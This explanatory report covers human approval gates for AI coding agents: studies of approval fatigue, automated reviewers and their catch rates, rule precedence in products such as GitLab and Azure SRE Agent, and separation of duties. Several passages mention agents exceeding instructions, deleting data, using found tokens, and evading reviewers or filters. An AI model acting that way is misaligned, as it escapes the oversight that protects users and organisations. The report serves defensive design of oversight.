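People also say they give riskier requests more attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. Someone who approves file reads without checking them but studies deletions would have a very high acceptance rate and could still be a good approver. These answers are self-reported, though, and a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

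### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. The clearest evidence of it is an experiment commissioned by Anthropic. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

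The exact figures warrant caution because Anthropic used these results to promote an automated alternative, and the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, since the testers had equally little at stake at the start and end of a session.

This 13.6% is well below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught with a conventional prompt. Those volunteers had no other work to do, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in the middle of a coding task, which is much closer to what an approver would face at work.

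Longer-term evidence comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, however, and the study did not measure its quality directly. Reviewing a pull request also takes longer and involves more reading than answering a permission prompt.

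Some users turn the approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports about agents and file systems, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever the script contains.

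### Asking less often

Organisations can reduce approvers' fatigue by asking less often, for example by using a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely but can't affect anything outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, which left 720 that would have interrupted someone. Sandboxes take effort to maintain because somebody has to configure each new capability. They also can't replace approval of a cloud deletion, which has to affect something outside the sandbox.

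Standing rules can cover actions outside the sandbox, but people often write them too broadly. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command by June 2026, and another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. An open mandate with exact limits would avoid this.

Asking people to set broad rules in advance does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three arrangements on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

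| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Person sets four standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

People with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, yet the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions until the actions came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, they approved 133 at that point. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so people also approved the ones that were missed in that arrangement.

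Yan can't explain why people with standing rules approved more when asked. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because people can welcome an action they didn't request. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the person to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A domain owner should therefore check a proposed rule before it covers anything destructive. AWS advises companies to review their approval records periodically for signs of fatigue and adjust which actions need approval.

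### Better displays or a second approver

A better display takes approvers longer to read. At the speeds in the ledger experiment, replacing 100 conventional prompts with the ledger would add about 28 minutes of reading. The added time is substantial for routine commands but small for a few deletions a week, so detailed displays suit the actions that still need approval after a company has removed unnecessary prompts.

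Summaries also create a new risk, because an approver may trust a confidently worded one even when the monitor has missed a step. Hossain and colleagues' display therefore shows where evidence is missing, but they have not yet tested how people respond to wrong or incomplete summaries.

A second approver is another option. AWS gives no measurements of how many more errors several reviewers catch, but the ledger experiment allows a rough estimate. Suppose two people see the conventional prompt, decide independently, and can each refuse the action. An unsafe request gets through only if both approve it:

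| Review | Unsafe requests caught | Benign requests approved | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Two people, conventional prompt | 1 − 0.55² = 69.8% | 0.917² = 84.0% | 33 s |
| One person, ledger | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

On these figures, one person with the ledger does slightly better than two people with the ordinary prompt for the same reading time. The differences are well within the experiment's uncertainty, but the calculation overstates how well the pair would do, because two people who read the same misleading description are likely to make the same mistake.

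Anthropic's experiment shows how errors can overlap, although it paired each tester with a software classifier rather than another person. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught only 6. A second approver probably helps more if given different information, such as the storage team's list of who reads the bucket, than if shown the same prompt.

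### Letting software review the requests

Automated review replaces the person with a model that allows or blocks each request. Anthropic introduced this as "auto mode" in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In the version Anthropic first described, a quick check flags suspicious actions and a slower one reconsiders them. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewing model to allow something dangerous.

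OpenAI's version reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review* describes it as changing the reviewer without granting the agent more permissions. After a denial, the agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. In the sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

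The companies' own tests of how much these reviewers catch give fairly similar results:

| Test | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, the commands planted among testers' prompts | 89% of 1,053 |
| Anthropic, real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 83% of 52 |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 90.3% |
| OpenAI, synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 99.3% |

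The 52 real cases are a small sample, but they are the most relevant to a company with a well-meaning agent. The same system wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (0.4%). Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

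Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents automated review as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. Yan cites an outside benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

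In the `reports-staging` deletion, for example, neither the user's request nor the tool call mentions the production report that reads the bucket. Anthropic has since given its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, but it would still need the storage team's access logs to find the report.

An automated approval also can't satisfy a rule that requires a person's consent. A company can still use automated review to block obvious mistakes before they reach the approver. The approver would then see few bad requests, so the company would need to keep checking that the approver still caught them.

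### What the catch rates are worth

The expected saving of $500 per request in the earlier production-deletion example is based on approvers catching half of all errors. The table below shows the saving with the catch rates from the experiments and the same 0.5% chance of error. The last column is for a smaller deletion with a $10,000 loss.

| Catch rate | Saving, $200,000 loss | Saving, $10,000 loss |
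|---|---|---|
| 75.8%, ledger | $758 | $37.90 |
| 45%, conventional prompt | $450 | $22.50 |
| 13.6%, Anthropic's testers | $136 | $6.80 |
| 5%, the same testers after 50 or more prompts | $50 | $2.50 |

For the production deletion, the ledger is worth $308 more per request than the conventional prompt. With the ledger, approvers would also wrongly refuse about six more requests in every 100. If each wrong refusal cost $100 to sort out, the benefit would fall by roughly $6 per request.

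The savings of $450 and $758 are probably too high for ordinary work. Half the requests in the ledger experiment were unsafe, whereas the example assumes one in 200, and people who rarely see a bad request have less reason to look for one. But asking for approval of the production deletion would still be worthwhile if approvers caught only 5% of bad requests, because it would save $50 and a review costs $10.

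For the smaller deletion, asking for approval is worthwhile if approvers catch 45% of bad actions, but not if they catch 13.6%. A company that overestimates how attentive its approvers are could therefore fill their day with prompts that cost more than they save. It can measure its own catch rate by occasionally showing approvers dangerous requests that the platform will never run and counting how many they refuse.

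## How does an organisation make approval compulsory, and who may approve?

An approver can catch a bad request only if it reaches them. If the person running the agent can switch off the approval prompt, approval is optional. To make it compulsory, an administrator has to set the rule, and the software has to enforce it where neither users nor agents can change it. A call should wait or fail if no rule covers it or if the software can't load the rules. Somebody also has to control changes to the rules.

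### Who can set and relax a rule

GitLab and Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud services, both let administrators allow a tool, require approval for it or deny it. They differ most in who can relax a rule.

In GitLab, the owner of a group of projects chooses a mode for each tool. A project's owner or maintainer can make the mode stricter for that project, but not looser. If the group requires approval for a tool that deletes files, a maintainer can deny the tool in one project but can't let it run without a prompt. GitLab states that the rules depend on the user's role and on whether the tool reads, writes or deletes, but its setup steps include only one mode per tool. A company that wants stricter rules for junior staff should therefore check that the product supports them.

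According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, rules in Azure SRE Agent use patterns that can include a command's arguments. For example, `bash(az * delete *)` covers deletions through Azure's command-line tool, so an administrator can treat them differently from other commands. The pattern doesn't cover Python, so an agent could delete the same data with a Python script unless the administrator adds another rule.

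| | GitLab | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | A tool | A tool, and its arguments if it runs commands |
| Who can require approval | Group owners; project owners and maintainers | Administrators |
| Who can relax a group-wide or global requirement | The group's owner | Any user, for one conversation |

### Which rule wins

The call to delete `reports-staging` matches both an ask rule for every bucket deletion and an allow rule for names ending in "-staging". Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a person has to approve the call. RunAgents uses the same order and denies any call that no rule matches, according to its *Policy model*.

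Azure SRE Agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so the allow rule would let the deletion run without approval. Any user can add this allow rule for their own conversation, and Microsoft presents this as a way to skip approval for a tool the user has already validated. In Autonomous mode, the software also approves calls that match an ask rule. An ask rule is therefore closer to a default than a requirement.

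An administrator can make approval compulsory with a hook, a check that runs before the tool does. A hook's decision outranks both the access rules and Autonomous mode, so if it returns "ask", a person has to approve the call. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global denial. Microsoft lets only administrators create hooks, and the software logs each override. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, an agent started by another agent (a child agent) can't pause for approval, so an "ask" blocks its command.

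*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how CUGA, IBM's open-source agent, handles several approval policies that match the same tool. CUGA applies the policy with the highest priority. Administrators can configure a policy to approve automatically, so a high-priority policy of this kind would override a lower-priority policy that requires a person's approval.

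| System | How it resolves a conflict | Result for `reports-staging` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, ask, allow | Ask |
| RunAgents | Deny, ask, allow, otherwise deny | Ask |
| GitLab, if the group asks and the project allows | The project can't relax the group's rule | Ask |
| Azure SRE Agent | Deny, allow, ask | Run without approval |
| CUGA | Highest priority | Depends on the priorities |

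For high-impact actions, the strictest matching rule should win. If allow counts as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, then:

**decision = the highest value among the matching rules**

Under this formula, adding a rule can never weaken the existing ones, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The drawback is that nobody can make an exception to a broad ask rule, so the administrator has to write a narrower ask rule instead. Exceptions to a broad allow rule still work. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* gives the example of allowing all `npm` commands but asking before `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public.

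### Does the software enforce the rules?

A software bug can stop an administrator's rule from taking effect. GitLab's bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes a fault in which the software looked up the rules for web sessions even when the user had started the agent from a command line or a code editor. Users still got a prompt for commands that an administrator had allowed in those local sessions. This was only an annoyance, but the same bug would have made the software miss a rule denying a command in a local session.

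The report also describes a more serious fault. The user's own program could send a list of permissions marked as already approved, so in principle it could turn "ask" into "allow". Under the proposed fix, the program couldn't loosen the administrator's rule.

As of August 2026, that fix was off by default. GitLab's *[FF] `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`*, the plan for releasing it, lists several problems to solve first. If the software hits an error while working out the rules for a session, it can drop the administrator's denials, although GitLab's documentation says the agent would then receive no tools. Somebody could also reuse a permissive access token from one session in a stricter one. GitLab's rules also have no effect on automated jobs on its build machines.

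The feature is still in beta, and other vendors may have similar faults that outsiders can't see. A company should test its own gate by attempting a forbidden action from every place where people can start the agent, and then repeat the test with the rule service offline. For deletions, keeping the credential where the agent can't use it without the gate's approval is still the stronger protection.

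Most of the evidence for CUGA concerns whether the agent completes its tasks, not whether approval works. With one model, for example, the share of insurance tasks completed rose from 75% to 100%. When Shlomov and colleagues examined which policies helped on a second benchmark, they credited the gains to other parts of the system, not to approvals. They do show the approval step in a demonstration, where an attacker rewords a request to get past an initial filter and the step pauses the agent before it can drop a database.

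### Changing the rules

Anyone who can edit the rules can bypass them. An administrator who wants to delete `reports-staging` could change "ask" to "allow", run the agent, then restore the old setting. GitLab plans to log every new or changed rule, which would help an investigator but wouldn't stop the deletion.

An organisation should therefore treat any change that relaxes an approval rule as a high-impact action that needs a second person's approval, while a change that tightens a rule can take effect at once. *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control for two-person approval of changes. As *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces it, two qualified people must approve and implement changes to the components that the organisation selects, and the approval rules are an obvious choice.

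The agent shouldn't be able to edit the rules either. If it runs with a group owner's credentials, it may be able to change the setting that blocks it, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found. Giving the agent a separate account without permission to change rules removes that route.

### User confirmation and administrator approval

Agno's documentation distinguishes two kinds of approval. In user confirmation, the person who asked the agent to act confirms the tool call. In administrator approval, the request goes to a designated approver with authority over that kind of action. For example, a user can ask for a $10,000 refund but shouldn't approve it. Agno recommends administrator approval for granting permissions, deploying to production and deleting customer data.

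GitLab's *UX Proposal* defines the approver under "Always ask" as the user who triggered the agent, which Agno would call user confirmation. This works well when the agent has misunderstood the request, because the user knows what they wanted, but badly when the user is dishonest or shares the agent's false belief. For example, the operations team thinks nobody uses `reports-staging`, so it would probably confirm the deletion.

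The domain owner is more likely to find that mistake. A storage engineer can read the access logs and knows how to restore a bucket, though they may not know why the environment must be deleted. An independent officer, such as a member of the security team, has no stake in finishing the task but usually knows least about the resource. The officer is most useful when the domain owner has a conflict of interest, for example when an identity engineer requests more access for their own team.

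Agno lets developers combine the two kinds. The operations manager can confirm that the company wants the bucket deleted, and a storage engineer can approve the deletion. If the company already has a change-management system with its own approvals, Agno can send the action to that system and wait for its response, so people don't have to approve the same change twice.

Agno also has an "audit" setting, which records a call without holding it. Agno's example is a tool that exports customer data. The setting is a poor choice for such a tool if the data leaves the company, because nobody can retrieve the copies afterwards.

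### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one can both request an action and approve it. A check that only compares the requester's name with the approver's can miss a violation when an agent submits the request. If Alice asks an agent to delete a storage bucket, the request may carry the agent's identity, and Alice could then approve it herself. The platform has to record who instructed the agent and prevent that person from approving the request. It should also exclude that person's other accounts.

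A stricter rule requires two people to approve an action. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls this dual authorisation and describes it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST leaves each organisation to choose which commands need it, and suggests rotating the duty among staff because the same two people could agree to approve each other's requests.

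The two approvers should have different knowledge so that they can also catch honest mistakes. If an agent asks to delete a production database, one approver could be a storage engineer who checks the backups, and the other could be the owner of the application that uses the database. Both should sign the same hash of the request. If the request changes after the first signature, the platform should discard that signature and restart the approval.

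### When the approver is away

Requiring named people makes delays more likely. Suppose each storage engineer has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others:

| Who may approve | Chance of a full approval within an hour |
|---|---|
| One named engineer | 80% |
| Two named engineers, both required | 64% |
| Any two of four engineers | 97% |
| Any two of four, when one of them made the request | 90% |

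A pool of approvers is much faster than a fixed pair. The real figures would be lower because the engineers would all be away on public holidays. A pool also lets a requester look for the most lenient member, but the platform can prevent this by choosing the approver itself.

If a request times out, AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or blocking the action. Another engineer from the same team is usually a better second reviewer than a manager, who may have the authority to approve a deletion but not the knowledge to judge it. AWS also recommends logging when the platform notified each reviewer, when they answered and any escalation. The company can then see whether one team is often late and add people to its pool of reviewers.

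### Emergency access

Waiting for approval can cause harm. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. It also describes an audited override, which lets people in chosen roles bypass an access control under conditions the organisation has set in advance. NIST's examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's critical work.

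Suppose an attacker is using the `deployer` role at 3 a.m. and nobody from the identity team answers. The on-call engineer could use an emergency account to suspend the role for four hours. The platform would alert the security team immediately. On the next working day, somebody who wasn't involved would check whether the emergency was real and whether the engineer did only what was needed to handle it.

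The emergency account should allow reversible actions that stop damage. It should not allow the engineer to delete `reports-staging`, because that deletion can wait until morning. The account should also close automatically. SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, which reproduces an older edition of NIST's catalogue, includes a control under which the system removes or disables emergency accounts after a set time.

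Microsoft suggests that an on-call engineer use a conversation-level allow rule as a temporary override. The rule is quick to add and ends with the conversation, but any user can add one at any time, so the override isn't limited to emergencies. If engineers use an override every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow, and the company should fix it.

### Approvers for the staging environment

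The operations manager can confirm the purpose of all three staging actions on one page. After that, each action needs approval from people who understand it:

| Action | Approver | If nobody answers | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `reports-staging` | A storage engineer, after the report's owner confirms that the report has moved | Another storage engineer, then block | None |
| Remove `deployer` | An identity engineer and the owner of the production pipeline that uses the role | A deputy for each, then block | Suspend the role for four hours |
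| Apply the plan | An infrastructure engineer who didn't write it, plus storage and identity engineers for the database and role it deletes | Another engineer from the same team, then block | None |

Removing the role needs two approvers because it could stop production releases, and the identity team may not know when the next release is due. None of the three actions gives anybody more access, so the security officer doesn't need to approve them. The officer approves any relaxation of the rules and reviews any use of the emergency account.

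### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the main legal rule on human oversight of AI, applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

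The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company might comply by monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. An approval gate alone wouldn't be enough, since a gate that holds deletions for approval doesn't necessarily let anyone stop the agent.

Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for identifications from certain remote biometric systems, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before an organisation acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

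These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.
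- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that other EU laws regulate.

Whether an agent is high-risk under these categories depends on its use, so a company can't assume that an operations tool is exempt. An agent that retires staging environments probably isn't high-risk, but one that rejects job applicants could be.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's catalogue, Singapore's framework and OWASP's list are guidance, although a contract or another law can make guidance binding.

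The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closest to the subject. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that the oversight still works. It acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. In a case study on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, IMDA also recommends enforcing approval through the system rather than the prompt where possible.

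The framework also includes an example from Dayos, a company that replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act after the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
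| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos would therefore leave the removal of `deployer` to a person. Its lowest tier offers less protection than it appears to. A password reset is easy to reverse, but an impostor who obtained one could read the account holder's files long before the next audit. An access request can also amount to a permission change, and in that tier only the requester confirms it.

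OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for AI agents. It describes the 2026 edition as practical, peer-reviewed guidance developed with the help of more than 100 experts. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, includes human approval for goal changes and high-impact actions among the defences against an attacker who redirects an agent.

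| Source | Status | Human approval or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Effective oversight of high-risk systems; two people for certain biometric identifications |
| NIST | Guidance | Two people for commands that the organisation selects |
| IMDA | Guidance | Approval at significant checkpoints |
| OWASP, as Aikido summarises it | Guidance | Approval for changes of goal and high-impact actions |

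None of these sources gives a list of actions that every company must hold for approval, so the choice stays with the organisation.

### The case against broad requirements

The time that approval takes is a decisive reason not to require it for every action, but a weak reason not to require it for the few that could do serious damage. If an agent makes 500 changes a day and each review takes two minutes, the company needs nearly 17 hours of reviewing a day, which is more than two full-time employees can do. If it reviews only deletions, permission changes and deployments, and there are ten of these a day, it can spend ten minutes on each and need only 100 minutes.

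A second objection is that human oversight may not work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the EU has made oversight compulsory without evidence that it reduces risk. The low catch rates with ordinary prompts support part of this criticism, but the better results with the ledger suggest that oversight can work if approvers get the right information. A rule requiring approval should therefore also specify what the approver must see.

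Compulsory approval can also shift blame onto the approver. Suppose a junior engineer has two minutes to approve a plan that a senior colleague has promised to finish by noon. If the plan deletes the wrong database, the record shows the junior engineer's signature but not the deadline. The senior colleague and the company can both cite the approval in their defence.

Separation of duties makes this worse if the company treats the second person as a formality. NIST's control on changes requires both people to be skilled enough to judge whether a change is correct, and Article 14's rule on biometric identification requires competence, training and authority. An approver who can't safely refuse a senior colleague lacks that authority. The company can assign the request to someone outside the requester's reporting line, and let approvers refuse or ask for more time without justifying it to the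 requester.

Responsibility should also match what each person could have known. The operations manager is responsible for the decision to retire the environment, and the storage team is responsible for the list of programs that read the bucket. If that list omitted the monthly report, the engineer who approved the deletion shouldn't be blamed for a dependency that the screen didn't show.
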